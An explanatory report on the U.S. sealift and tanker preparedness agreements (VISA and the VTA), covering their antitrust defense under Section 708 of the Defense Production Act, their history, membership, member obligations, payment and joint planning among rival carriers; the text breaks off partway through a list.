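# The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, the Voluntary Tanker Agreement and standing preparedness agreements under the Defense Production Act

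## What are the sealift agreements, and why do they need antitrust protection?

The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) and the Voluntary Tanker Agreement (VTA) are standing arrangements between the United States government and commercial shipping companies. Under VISA, dry-cargo carriers commit ships, containers, port terminals and related services to the Defense Department for use in a war or other military emergency. ("Intermodal" cargo travels in one container by ship, rail and truck.) The VTA covers tankers that carry refined fuel. Companies join in peacetime and plan for emergencies with the government and with each other. Many of them compete for the same business, so planning together exposes them to antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives them a defense.

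The agreements exist because the military owns too few ships to move and supply a large force overseas. Ships carry about 90 percent of the dry cargo that U.S. forces need, according to *Ready Reserve Force* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The government keeps some vessels, chiefly the Ready Reserve Force, a fleet of former commercial ships that sit inactive until a crisis. Private companies have to provide much of the rest. Fuel poses a similar problem. Earlier planning studies concluded that the military could charter foreign tankers on the open market wherever demand exceeded the capacity of U.S.-owned ones. The *FY20 NDAA Fuel Tanker Study* (2021) gives reasons to revisit that conclusion, among them a 2018 defense strategy that named Russia and China as competitors and called for planners to expect opposition in every domain.

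U.S. Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), the military command that contracts for the ships and uses them, signs with each carrier separately under both agreements, but planning how to use the ships can require competitors to coordinate. An armored unit might need one company's roll-on/roll-off ships, a second company's terminal and a third company's container chassis, all at one port in the same week. The current VISA text, the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024), allows carriers to make agreements to charter space on each other's vessels, share equipment and wharves, and coordinate ship movements. The Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022) requires tanker companies that join the VTA to make ships available to other members on request. The aim is for each member to carry a proportionate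 share of the military's demand where possible, and for none to fall too far behind in serving its civilian customers. To arrange any of this in advance, the companies have to discuss what capacity they have, which routes it serves and what they could spare.

### Antitrust law and talks among rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every commercial contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, restrict output, or divide up customers or territories are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. The prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and evidence that the prices were fair or the purpose was good is not a defense.

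Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They ask how much power the firms have in their market, how the agreement affected competition, and whether it brought benefits that the firms could not have achieved in a less restrictive way. Defendants often win, but the cases are slow, expensive and hard to predict. Private plaintiffs who win under either approach recover three times their losses. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as felonies, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though it generally reserves criminal charges for the per se offenses.

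Discussions of capacity among competing carriers are sensitive under antitrust law because capacity strongly affects freight rates. Suppose three container lines meet to settle which ships each would withdraw from the Pacific trade if a war began in Asia. Each would learn roughly how much space its rivals could still offer commercial shippers, and could set its own rates accordingly. Courts usually assess an exchange of information alone under the rule of reason, but they also accept it as evidence of an unspoken agreement on price or output, which is illegal per se. If the lines also agree that each will supply a fixed share of the Defense Department's needs, that can look like dividing a market, even if the department asked them to do it.

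Good intentions are a weak defense to such a charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because it protected public safety. Informal encouragement from officials is also a weak defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and approved their joint buying programs. The Court held that informal approval conferred no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not followed it. Carriers that coordinated their ships with only a general's request to rely on would risk a similar result.

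Shipping already has a partial antitrust exemption under the Shipping Act of 1984. Common carriers, which run scheduled services for the general public, can file vessel-sharing agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, and the filed agreements are exempt from the antitrust laws. But the exemption does not cover contract carriers, which hire out to particular shippers and can also join VISA, or tankers on charter.

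### What Section 708 permits, and which agencies run it

Section 708 (50 U.S.C. § 4558) lets the President consult industry, finance, agriculture, labor and other interests about making a voluntary agreement, after finding that the national defense, or the programs that prepare for it, may face a direct threat. The President may delegate this power to a Senate-confirmed official, who needs the Attorney General's prior approval. Before the agreement can take effect, the Attorney General must also find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The Department of Justice (2022) applied this test when it cleared the present VTA. Members may adopt plans of action, which are documented methods for carrying out the agreement. A company facing a civil or criminal antitrust case can defend itself by proving that it acted within the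 agreement and followed the rules. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

Antitrust protection for such agreements dates to the Second World War, when the War Production Board could make participants immune from prosecution by certifying to the Attorney General that industry needed to act collectively. Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, traces the later history. In 1950 Congress began requiring the Attorney General's specific approval instead of only notice. More than 70 agreements were formed during the Korean War and just after it. Under one of them, Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed each posted a representative to Air Force offices in Wichita, where they exchanged technical information on the B-47 bomber in a group chaired by an Air Force colonel. Congress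 narrowed the power in 1955, the program was nearly dormant by the mid-1960s, and amendments in 1975 added more procedural requirements.

Analytic Sciences also described a voluntary agreement as a last resort, to be used only when no other method would serve. If officials only want industry's advice, an advisory committee can supply it. Even the B-47 committee might have achieved its savings on master tooling by using common subcontractors, without antitrust relief. The same objection applies to sealift, since separate contracts with each carrier would secure many ships. But those contracts would not allow the carriers to work out among themselves how to pool terminals or cover for one another's missing vessels. The case for VISA and the VTA depends on how useful that coordination would be in a crisis.

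The Maritime Administration (MARAD), part of the Transportation Department, sponsors both agreements. The President has delegated the Section 708 power to the Secretary of Transportation, among others, and the Secretary has delegated it to the head of MARAD. MARAD accepts carriers into the agreements and checks whether the military's claims on their ships would seriously damage civilian trade. USTRANSCOM works out how much capacity a military operation would need, negotiates the contracts and uses the ships. The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division makes the finding on competition after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces federal antitrust law.

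The agreements are on standby most of the time. In VISA, standby runs from a carrier's acceptance until any stage is activated, and again between activations. During standby, ships stay in ordinary commercial trade while their owners attend planning meetings at their own expense. Section 708 did not explicitly recognize a "standby" voluntary agreement when Analytic Sciences examined it; MARAD wrote the idea into the agreements themselves.

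Activation is the order that calls on committed ships. VISA is activated in three stages. Stages I and II use capacity that carriers have promised in contracts negotiated beforehand, and Stage III adds more when those commitments and any volunteers fall short. The VTA has no stages, though USTRANSCOM can ask for all or part of it. Activating the VTA requires a "tanker capacity emergency," which means the commander of USTRANSCOM must find that neither the charter market nor other voluntary arrangements can supply the tankers U.S. forces abroad need, and the Secretary of Defense must approve.

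The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (1995), the notice that established VISA, set the order for obtaining ships. Existing contracts came first, then government-owned and allied ships, then volunteers among the members, then contracts with non-members. Activation of Stages I and II came only after all of these. The military was to try every other commercial channel again before activating Stage III. The step after Stage III was requisition, the compulsory taking of ships in a war or national emergency.

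### How the agreements began

The tanker agreement is the older of the two, but its starting date is unclear. The Maritime Administration's *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007), a notice with a proposed new text, describes the version of August 25, 1983 in one place as the last published and in another as the agreement's first appearance. Maritime Reporter's *MarAd Publishes Amendment To Defense Production Act Of 1950* (1992) reported an amendment to the "Revised" agreement, under which tanker owners and charterers agreed to make tankers and tank space available in a national emergency. The 1983 text was not fully replaced until the Maritime Administration's *Final Text of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2008).

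For dry cargo, the Defense Department had the Sealift Readiness Program, a standby arrangement under the Merchant Marine Act of 1936. It covered carriers that took certain federal subsidies or signed contracts to carry military cargo. U.S. sealift faced a large test in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States began moving an army to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield.

At first, three quarters of the ships in the government's own Ready Reserve Force missed their deadlines, mainly because of their poor condition and trouble finding crews, according to GAO. A Department of Defense audit concluded that U.S.-owned sealift could not have met the initial surge alone. The military paid $91 million for 105 foreign-flag ships to carry 6.8 million square feet of the surge cargo. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Crisis Exposed U.S. Deployment Flaws, Official Says* quoted Warren Leback,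 then head of MARAD, as saying during the build-up, "As long as we don't start shooting, everything's fine." He warned that sealift would struggle to supply the troops if fighting broke out.

The war was weaker evidence for an agreement among carriers than this might suggest. The cargo arrived, and the charter market, which needed no antitrust defense, responded well enough to reduce the need for the Sealift Readiness Program or requisition. GAO's *Military Sealift Command Contracts for Operation Desert Shield* found that the Navy's shipping arm obtained adequate competition by sending solicitations electronically to known shipowners and brokers, and that the prices it paid were reasonable in the circumstances.

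The military had to improvise a great deal during the war. Before Desert Shield, there were no established rates for military container cargo to the Middle East. USTRANSCOM also had no operational plan for such a contingency and no agreed wartime procedures with its own components and the armed services, according to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm*. Contracts would fix rates in advance, and a forum for planning with the carriers would fill some of the gaps in planning. These measures could do little to reduce confusion inside the military or make foreign owners more willing to sail next time, though a firm claim on U.S.-flag ships would make the military less dependent on foreign ones.

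MARAD published a draft of VISA on August 17, 1994 and held a public meeting two weeks later. After more talks with USTRANSCOM and the shipping industry, MARAD issued the notice of October 19, 1995, with the concurrence of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The notice set out all three stages, but everyone involved agreed that Stages I and II needed more work, so only Stage III commitments took effect.

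Secretary of Defense William Cohen approved VISA on January 30, 1997 (Maritime Administration, 2019). On February 13, MARAD published the full text it was then ready to implement, the *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (Maritime Administration, 1997). MARAD now counts that as VISA's first publication, although the 1995 notice also contained a complete text.

The 1995 and 1997 versions differ in ways that matter for antitrust. The 1995 text let members "pool", which it defined to include dividing cargo, revenues, losses and trade routes by formula. The same definition barred pool members from discussing rates, revenues or losses with each other, so it is hard to see how they could have agreed on the formula. In 1997 MARAD replaced pooling with Carrier Coordination Agreements, separate agreements to share ships, space, equipment and terminals in a crisis. The new definition dropped revenues,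 losses and trade routes, which moved VISA further from conduct that courts condemn per se.

MARAD also lost some control over the amount of capacity committed to Stages I and II. Under the 1995 text, it had to approve the amount. From 1997, it reviewed the amount and warned USTRANSCOM of any serious harm to commercial shipping, and USTRANSCOM could either adjust the stages or justify leaving them unchanged.

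Both agreements are now linked to federal programs that pay operators to keep militarily useful ships under the U.S. flag. The table shows the arrangements under the 2024 VISA text and the 2022 VTA text.

| | VISA | VTA |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Dry cargo, including liquids in packages such as bottled water | Refined petroleum products in bulk |
| Planning forum | Joint Planning Advisory Group | Tanker Requirements Committee |
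| Linked subsidy program | Maritime Security Program | Tanker Security Program |
| Current expiry | October 1, 2029 | November 2027, five years after publication |

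## Who can join, what do members promise, and what do they get in return?

Any company that operates U.S.-flag ships and is organized under the laws of a state, a U.S. territory or the District of Columbia can join VISA. The company sends an application to the Maritime Administration (MARAD) and signs a contingency contract with USTRANSCOM. The contract creates the legal duty to perform and sets how the government will calculate payment. Under MARAD's 2024 text of the agreement, membership takes effect once both agencies have signed, and the contract must cover at least Stage III.

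The Maritime Administration's *Instructions for Enrollment in the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) Program* (2025) estimates that the application takes about five hours. The form still incorporates the 2014 text of VISA, which the agency replaced in October 2024.

An American subsidiary of a foreign group qualifies if it meets the rules for registering ships under the U.S. flag. For a corporation, those rules require an American chief executive and chairman and limit the number of foreign directors. The applicant also has to explain how its ownership might affect the government's access to its ships. A U.S. subsidiary counts as part of a member's fleet if the member owns more than half of it, while a foreign subsidiary counts only if MARAD specifically approves.

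Each ship must also be able to carry military cargo, including hazardous cargo, across an ocean, and the applicant proves this with documents such as Coast Guard inspection certificates. Tugs and barges can join if the operator shows that powerful enough tugs will be available for every barge.

Operators of tankers, and of tug-and-barge units built to work as one vessel, can apply to join the VTA if their vessels exceed 20,000 deadweight tons (the total weight a ship can carry, including cargo, fuel, stores and crew). MARAD admits smaller vessels case by case if they meet a national security need. Unlike VISA, the VTA does not limit entry to companies organized under U.S. law. Military fuel has to stay uncontaminated, so a chemical tanker or a ship that has been carrying crude can contribute only once it is certified to meet the Defense Department's quality standards.

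While the Maritime Administration (MARAD) was revising the VTA, one commenter asked it to admit only tankers that trade internationally. MARAD refused in its 2022 notice because it wanted as much U.S.-flag tonnage as it could get. Domestic tankers therefore remained eligible, but their operators have not enrolled them.

### Who has joined

The Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026) lists every privately owned, self-propelled U.S.-flag cargo ship of 1,000 gross tons or more and the programs each belongs to. On April 4, 2026, there were 188 ships, of which 101 were in VISA, with a combined 4.26 million deadweight tons, and 14 were in the VTA, with about 566,000 deadweight tons. The Maritime Administration's *U.S.-flag fleet dashboard* (2026) also shows 101 ships in VISA and 14 in the VTA.

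VISA includes nearly nine in ten of the dry-cargo ships on the list, while the VTA includes fewer than one in five of the tankers. The ships' sources of income help to explain the gap. Some receive a federal subsidy through the Maritime Security Program (MSP) or the Tanker Security Program (TSP). Others are eligible under the Jones Act, which reserves trade between U.S. ports for ships built in the United States, owned by its citizens and crewed by its mariners.

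| Ships on the April 2026 list | Dry-cargo ships in VISA | Tankers in the VTA |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized (MSP or TSP) | 60 of 60 | 9 of 9 |
| Jones Act eligible | 26 of 36 | 0 of 56 |
| Neither | 15 of 17 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 101 of 113 | 14 of 75 |

All the subsidized ships are enrolled in VISA because their operators must take part. Almost every large working ship in the domestic dry-cargo trades has also joined. Of the ten Jones Act dry-cargo ships that haven't, eight are small coastal freighters and one is laid up. No Jones Act tanker has joined, although MARAD classes 44 of them as militarily useful.

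Of the five VTA tankers without a subsidy, three were on long-term charter to Military Sealift Command, the Navy's shipping arm. The other two were the *Everglades Trader* and the *Redwood Trader*, both operated by U.S. Marine Management. Three of the five are well under the 20,000-ton threshold, so MARAD must have used its discretion to admit them.

Still, the VTA has grown. *Voluntary Tanker Agreement Vessels* (2012) listed two ships. Most of the growth has come through the TSP, which enrolled its first nine tankers in July 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2023). In the month before the April 2026 list, the U.S.-flag fleet lost one tanker, and the TSP and VTA counts each fell by one.

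VISA's membership is wider than the ship count suggests, because the fleet report leaves out tugs and barges. The list *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement Participants* (2012) named 55 companies, from Maersk and Matson to towing firms such as Dann Marine. A 2017 Maritime Administration fact sheet, *Maritime Security Program (MSP) Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) Program*, also gave 55 companies, with 97 oceangoing ships and 303 tugs, barges and other vessels. Two companies ran more than a third of the 101 ships in 2026. The American arm of the Danish group Maersk managed 23, all subsidized, and Matson operated 15, nearly all in domestic trade.

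### What VISA can call on, and when

USTRANSCOM first asks for volunteers. It sends the request to members and other carriers at the same time, but gives first priority to members that have signed Stage I or Stage II contracts and can do the job. Volunteers can ask to sail on the terms of their contingency contracts. If USTRANSCOM later activates a stage, the capacity a member has already volunteered counts toward its commitment.

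If too few carriers volunteer, the commander of USTRANSCOM can activate Stage I, and then Stage II if the operation needs more capacity. The Secretary of Defense must approve each activation. The contingency contracts already set out how USTRANSCOM will pay the carriers in both stages.

For Stage III, the commander again needs the Secretary of Defense's approval. The Secretary of Defense also asks the Secretary of Transportation to allocate ships under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power to direct private resources to defense needs. MARAD then decides which ships and equipment go to the military. Everything members have committed to VISA is available at this stage.

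The 2024 text is less clear about payment in Stage III. Under one provision, carriers are paid the rates in their contingency contracts. Under another, USTRANSCOM concludes contracts "using standard negotiating procedures" after MARAD has allocated the ships, and the government can still requisition a ship until its contract is signed. A carrier still negotiating at that stage would have little leverage to hold out for more money.

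USTRANSCOM can also activate part of a stage. It might take some of every member's committed capacity, or all the capacity of a few members whose ships suit the operation. The commander notifies MARAD of each activation, and MARAD notifies the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.

### How much a VISA member commits

To carry the Defense Department's peacetime cargo, a carrier must commit at least 50 percent of its total U.S.-flag capacity to Stage III. Carriers that operate only in domestic trade must also commit half. Carriers must commit 100 percent of the capacity of their ships in the MSP. Ships on long-term charter to the Defense Department do not count, because the military already controls them.

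Under the Maritime Administration's enrollment instructions, a carrier's Stage III commitment is either all of its Maritime Security Program capacity or half of its entire U.S.-flag capacity, whichever is larger. The agency counts only space the military could use. On a roll-on/roll-off ship, for example, a deck counts only if it has more than seven feet five inches of clearance and can bear more than 150 pounds per square foot.

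Suppose a carrier has six U.S.-flag container ships, each with militarily useful space for 2,000 twenty-foot containers (2,000 TEU). One is on charter to the Defense Department, so it isn't counted, which leaves 10,000 TEU. Two of the other five are in the MSP and have a combined capacity of 4,000 TEU. Half of the remaining capacity is 5,000 TEU, which is more than the MSP ships' capacity, so the carrier commits 5,000 TEU to Stage III. If it later brought two more of its ships into the MSP, its subsidized capacity and its commitment would both rise to 8,000 TEU.

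Under the instructions, carriers also count each subsidized ship at 100 percent and every other ship at 50 percent. For the original fleet, those entries would total 7,000 TEU, more than the 5,000 that the formula gives. The instructions state that the larger amount determines the commitment, which is good for carriers with mixed fleets.

Commitments to Stages I and II are part of the Stage III total. The Defense Department sets minimum levels for them every year, and a carrier normally has to accept the minimums to win a military shipping contract lasting a year or more. If this carrier's minimums were 1,000 TEU for Stage I and another 1,500 for Stage II, USTRANSCOM could call on a total of 1,000 TEU in Stage I, 2,500 by Stage II and 5,000 by Stage III. If the carrier had already volunteered 600 TEU, it would have to provide only 400 more to meet its Stage I commitment.

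The carrier could also offer more than the minimum for Stages I and II, which would earn it extra consideration when the Defense Department divides up peacetime cargo. If it wins a contract because of the larger offer, that offer becomes binding. Domestic carriers have no minimums for these stages but can volunteer for them.

Under these rules, VISA could supply at most 4.26 million deadweight tons, because many unsubsidized ships count at only half their capacity. MSP ships, which operators must commit in full, account for 3.03 million of those tons.

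### What VTA members owe

Each member of the VTA promises tanker capacity in proportion to its share of the tonnage that all members control. Suppose three companies control 200,000, 120,000 and 80,000 deadweight tons, or 400,000 in all. If the Defense Department needs 100,000 tons, they must provide 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tons respectively.

MARAD can allow departures from the exact shares because companies can send only whole ships. Most of the larger tankers on the VTA list carry around 50,000 tons, so the company that owes 20,000 tons might have to send a ship more than twice that size or send nothing. USTRANSCOM might need only some of the tankers, and it consults the members' planning committee on which would suit the emergency best.

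Controlled tonnage means militarily useful tankers of more than 20,000 deadweight tons that the member or its U.S. affiliates own, if the ships fly the U.S. flag or another flag that the planning committee accepts. It also includes ships of any flag that the member has chartered from others for at least another six months. It excludes ships that the member has chartered out for that long, and ships whose owners cancel a charter under a war clause, a common term that frees an owner when fighting breaks out. Members report their controlled tonnage twice a year. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2023) describes these reports as listing each ship a member owns, charters or has under contract, with its size and flag.

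A member cannot always send the ships that determine its share. For example, a tanker it has chartered for eight months counts toward its controlled tonnage, but the member does not have to provide that tanker to the military for a one-year term. It would then have to supply its share with other ships.

Members must make tankers available to one another if MARAD invokes this duty on the planning committee's advice, which helps to even out these mismatches. If the smallest company in the example sent a 50,000-ton ship, MARAD could ask the largest to lend it a tanker for its civilian trade. VISA has no equally direct duty, though its members can make Carrier Coordination Agreements.

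Companies that receive TSP payments must keep every TSP tanker in the VTA. The proportional formula applies only to members that receive no such payments. It mattered little for the 14 tankers on the April 2026 list, because nine were in the TSP, three were too small to count, and the remaining two had the same operator. The formula would matter much more if the Jones Act tankers joined.

### What the military pays for tankers

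The Maritime Administration's 2022 text sets the price of a VTA charter at the prevailing market rate when the ship is due to load. USTRANSCOM's contracting officer determines that rate, using federal rules for judging whether a price is fair and reasonable. The government normally uses time charters, under which it pays the same daily rate for the whole charter.

Tanker rates can climb steeply in a crisis, and an owner called up under the VTA would benefit from a rise before loading. Rate changes after loading would not affect what the owner is paid. VISA carriers are less likely to benefit from a spike because they settle much of the pricing for Stages I and II in advance.

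USTRANSCOM both buys the shipping and determines the market rate for it. One commenter suggested giving MARAD a role in setting the rate, but MARAD declined, saying this would confuse lines of authority and probably duplicate work. Owners who object to USTRANSCOM's method can raise this with USTRANSCOM or in the planning committee, which the two agencies co-chair.

### What members get in return

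The main benefit of joining is access to military cargo. Federal law generally reserves this cargo for U.S.-flag ships, and both agreements give members the first opportunity to carry it, in peacetime and in a crisis, as long as they can meet the military's operational needs. However, a ship's flag matters more than membership, so members' U.S.-flag ships come first, followed by non-members' U.S.-flag ships. Services that combine U.S.-flag and foreign-flag ships are next, again with members ahead of non-members. Foreign-owned ships under foreign flags come last.

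Peacetime cargo matters to tanker owners too. Four of the six commenters on the draft VTA asked for incentives to carry government cargo in peacetime, to keep the fleet viable. MARAD replied that members would receive priority for peacetime contracts, and it added "first opportunity" wording modeled on VISA. But MARAD seldom hires ships itself. It can certify that a tanker belongs to the VTA, while the agency with the cargo awards the contract.

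The MSP and TSP subsidies help cover the cost of operating under the U.S. flag, which is usually higher than under a foreign flag. The Maritime Administration's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) describes the agency's support for commercial vessels and product tankers as intended to help them compete globally. In 2023, the TSP had room for up to ten tankers, subject to limits on size and age.

War risk insurance covers losses from acts of war, and commercial insurers may withdraw it or raise its price when a ship heads for a combat zone. Under VISA, the Transportation Department provides insurance at no premium if commercial cover is not available on reasonable terms, and all enrolled ships are eligible. Under the VTA, the Defense Department pays the increase in premiums on time-chartered tankers, or the government provides the insurance. For voyage charters, which cover a single trip, the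 Defense Department reimburses increases that insurers announce after the parties have set the rate.

Carriers also worry about losing customers while the military is using their ships. An MSP or TSP operator can temporarily replace a called-up ship with a foreign-flag one, which can carry government cargo normally reserved for U.S.-flag ships. To carry military cargo, the replacement also needs a waiver under VISA or USTRANSCOM's agreement under the VTA. VISA members without a subsidy can also use foreign-flag replacements for their usual military cargo, under procedures that USTRANSCOM sets.

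Domestic carriers face a harder problem because the Jones Act keeps foreign ships out of their trade. If a VISA activation takes a carrier's ships and causes a general shortage of Jones Act vessels, the carrier can apply for a waiver to use another ship of roughly equal capacity. Under the VTA, MARAD can request the waiver. The Secretary of Homeland Security grants it, but either MARAD or the Department of Homeland Security could find no general shortage. A carrier that joins therefore risks having a competitor serve its customers while its own ships are in military service.

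Planning meetings may be a small benefit. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Tanker Agreement*, an earlier program page, stated that operators who enrolled would receive information they could not otherwise get.

### How members leave

A VISA member can leave by giving MARAD written notice, and its membership ends 30 days later. If USTRANSCOM has already activated the member's contingency contract, the member must first complete the work under that contract. It must also honor any separate contracts with the Defense Department after leaving.

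The VTA has no fixed notice period for withdrawal. A member names its departure date in writing and remains responsible for obligations it took on before then. The previous version, from 2008, was stricter. According to the earlier program page, companies committed their ships for at least a full fiscal year, enrollment renewed automatically, and a member needed MARAD's approval to leave.

An MSP operator must stay in VISA for the original term of its subsidy contract, even if it gives up the subsidy early. The same rule applies to TSP operators in the VTA. The Attorney General can modify either agreement without the members' consent after consulting the agencies involved, so subsidized operators may be bound for years by new terms that an unsubsidized carrier could avoid by leaving within weeks.

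### How voluntary is membership?

Federal law requires operators that take the subsidies to join an emergency preparedness agreement, which the TSP's regulations define as a voluntary agreement under Section 708. This requirement accounts for 60 of VISA's 101 ships and nine of the VTA's 14.

Carriers without a subsidy are formally freer to stay out, but U.S.-flag ships in foreign trade compete with cheaper foreign vessels, and government cargo can determine whether keeping the flag is profitable. A carrier that depends on military freight can decline to commit half its fleet only if it can afford to lose that business. The government can also requisition non-members' ships in a war, and the VTA lists balancing the burden among companies as one reason to do so. Non-members would also have no seat on the planning committee and no antitrust protection under the agreement.

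The case for calling membership voluntary is that no carrier has to apply for a subsidy or bid for military cargo, and those that do know the conditions. Governments routinely attach conditions to payments. Carriers also face possible requisition whether or not they join, although membership gives them some credit for what they have already provided. MARAD must consider VISA commitments when it chooses ships to requisition, and it counts requisitioned tankers toward a VTA member's share.

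The owners of Jones Act tankers have stayed out of the VTA entirely and continue to trade, which is good evidence that companies can refuse to join. They probably stay out because they already have a protected domestic market and the VTA offers them little beyond priority for cargo they may not need. Jones Act dry-cargo carriers have a similarly protected market and no MSP subsidy, yet most of their larger ships are in VISA. Many of those ships serve Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico, where the military has bases to supply, so the carriers may join for the peacetime cargo.

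Membership is voluntary, but a company is less free to decline if more of its income comes from the government. The agreements alone seem to attract few companies. Most eligible ships are enrolled where the government offers a subsidy or valuable cargo, but almost no tankers are enrolled where their owners are offered neither.

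## How do rival carriers plan together, and who watches them?

VISA members plan together in the Joint Planning Advisory Group, and VTA members in the Tanker Requirements Committee. MARAD and USTRANSCOM co-chair both forums and jointly decide when to convene them. Both forums include every member company and maritime labor. The tanker committee also includes Military Sealift Command and the energy branch of the Defense Logistics Agency. The co-chairs can invite anyone else they need.

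Under the Maritime Administration's 2024 text of VISA, the advisory group analyzes how much shipping the Defense Department would need in a contingency and identifies commercial capacity to meet that need. It then recommends a "concept of operations," a plan that matches the carriers' ships, ports and inland transport to the cargo. USTRANSCOM can ask the group for the same help with exercises and special movements of cargo.

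The tanker committee does all this for fuel. It also advises MARAD on how much suitable capacity each member controls and suggests equipment that would make commercial tankers more useful to the military.

Under the Maritime Administration's 2022 text of the VTA, the committee also calculates how much capacity each member must provide under the proportional formula, so rivals help work out one another's obligations. Officials could limit what members learn by telling each company only its own share and the total. That would work with a dozen members, but with only two, each could find the other's share by subtracting its own from the total.

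The co-chairs of each forum can set up working groups to develop particular plans. MARAD and USTRANSCOM each appoint a co-chair for every working group, so the agreements provide for no planning group run by carriers alone.

Carriers and the Defense Department may not use either forum to negotiate or discuss contracts with each other. Neither agreement expressly forbids carriers to discuss rates among themselves, but discussing rates is not one of the forums' listed tasks, so a carrier would struggle to claim antitrust protection for such a conversation.

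Planning and contracting are hard to keep apart. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group* (1998) announced a meeting that February whose agenda included developing draft carrier commitments for Stages I and II. The size of a carrier's commitment helps determine how much peacetime cargo it wins. If the carriers discussed their drafts in front of each other, they learned what competitors for the same cargo were prepared to offer. In December 2002, the group ran an exercise on the sealift contracting process, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)* (2002). Rehearsing the steps of a contract is different from bargaining over its terms, but the co-chairs have to keep the two separate during the meeting.

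### From a military requirement to a shipping plan

In April 1997, two months after MARAD published the full VISA text, the advisory group spent two days at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois planning sealift for a war in Northeast Asia. The planners started from the approved war plan for the region. They used a computer model to assign as much cargo as possible to government-controlled ships, counting repeat voyages, and the remaining cargo became the requirement for commercial carriers. USTRANSCOM broke that requirement down by week, place of origin, loading port, destination port and type of space, such as twenty-foot containers or square feet of deck.

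USTRANSCOM then drafted a plan for the carriers to criticize. The plan assumed that the military would call on 15 percent of each carrier's U.S.-flag capacity in the first week of the war (Stage I) and 40 percent from the second week on (Stage II). It also assumed that carriers would have five days' notice and that nobody would volunteer extra ships. Regular container services could carry general supplies but not ammunition.

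The planners also had to convert each carrier's capacity into a weekly flow of cargo. They divided the capacity it had to provide at each stage by the weeks its ships would take to reach the war. For example, a carrier with 10,000 TEU of U.S.-flag capacity and a two-week crossing would have to provide 4,000 TEU by Stage II, which the planners would count as 2,000 TEU a week. But the formula leaves out the voyage home, so over a long war the same ships could sustain only about half that rate.

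VISA planners at the time distinguished four ways to use a carrier's ships:

- The carrier takes military cargo on its normal commercial route.
- The carrier diverts ships from that route to reach the military's ports.
- The carrier keeps control of its ships but runs them on a route that the Defense Department sets.
- The Defense Department charters the ships and directs them itself.

In the 1997 exercise, planners used regular services that went near the war or could connect with a smaller ship that did. Otherwise, they used individual ships.

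The carriers reviewed the draft and offered changes, which USTRANSCOM and a contractor worked into the plan. The carriers kept its basic approach but warned that the timetable would disrupt their commercial routes and affect U.S. ports. They also wanted the military to return containers and chassis promptly, because the ships could not keep cargo moving without them. Some basic questions remained unresolved, including how to measure capacity consistently and whether ships already on long-term charter to the military should count toward a carrier's commitment. USTRANSCOM agreed to look for ways to spread the work more evenly, because the plan relied heavily on two or three carriers.

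This planning was useful, and much of it would have been difficult to do by consulting each carrier alone. A carrier can say how many ships it could spare, but several carriers have to compare plans to find out that they are all counting on the same terminal. The discussion was also of a kind that worries antitrust lawyers, because the carriers talked about their current capacity, including their foreign-flag capacity. While the carriers worked on the draft, government representatives met separately about Stage III. Some officials may have stayed with the carriers, but there was probably less supervision during that part of the exercise.

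The advisory group can only recommend a concept of operations. Once officials have accepted one, a carrier must, under the 2024 text, tell MARAD and USTRANSCOM before changing a vessel-sharing agreement in a way that reduces the capacity the plan relies on.

A later exercise used the carriers to check a military estimate. According to the Federal Register's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)* (2006), 17 companies met in July 2006 to compare their capacity with the Mobility Capabilities Study, a Defense Department assessment of transport needs. Margaret LeClaire of USTRANSCOM asked them to be creative and to collaborate where necessary. They generally agreed that the industry had more capability than the study had assumed.

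The carriers had an interest in that answer, since a larger estimate of commercial capacity strengthens the case for giving them military cargo. They acknowledged that it rested on many assumptions and that someone still had to examine equipment, ports, inland links, market conditions and seasonal trade. James Caponiti, the MARAD official who helped lead the exercise, was more critical a year later, at the group's August 2007 meeting. He said earlier exercises had assumed little disruption to commercial and military activity, which might not be true of a real activation. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)/Joint Planning Advisory Group (JPAG)* (2007) describes that meeting as a test of activation for two military contingencies at once.

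### Carrier Coordination Agreements

A concept of operations might depend on two carriers sharing a ship or a terminal. VISA provides for this through Carrier Coordination Agreements, which carriers make with each other. At least one party must be a VISA member, but the others can be outsiders. The agreements can cover four kinds of sharing:

- chartering whole ships, or part of the space on them
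- sharing containers, chassis, cargo-handling equipment and related transport equipment
- sharing wharves, warehouses, marshaling yards and other terminal facilities
- coordinating the movement of ships

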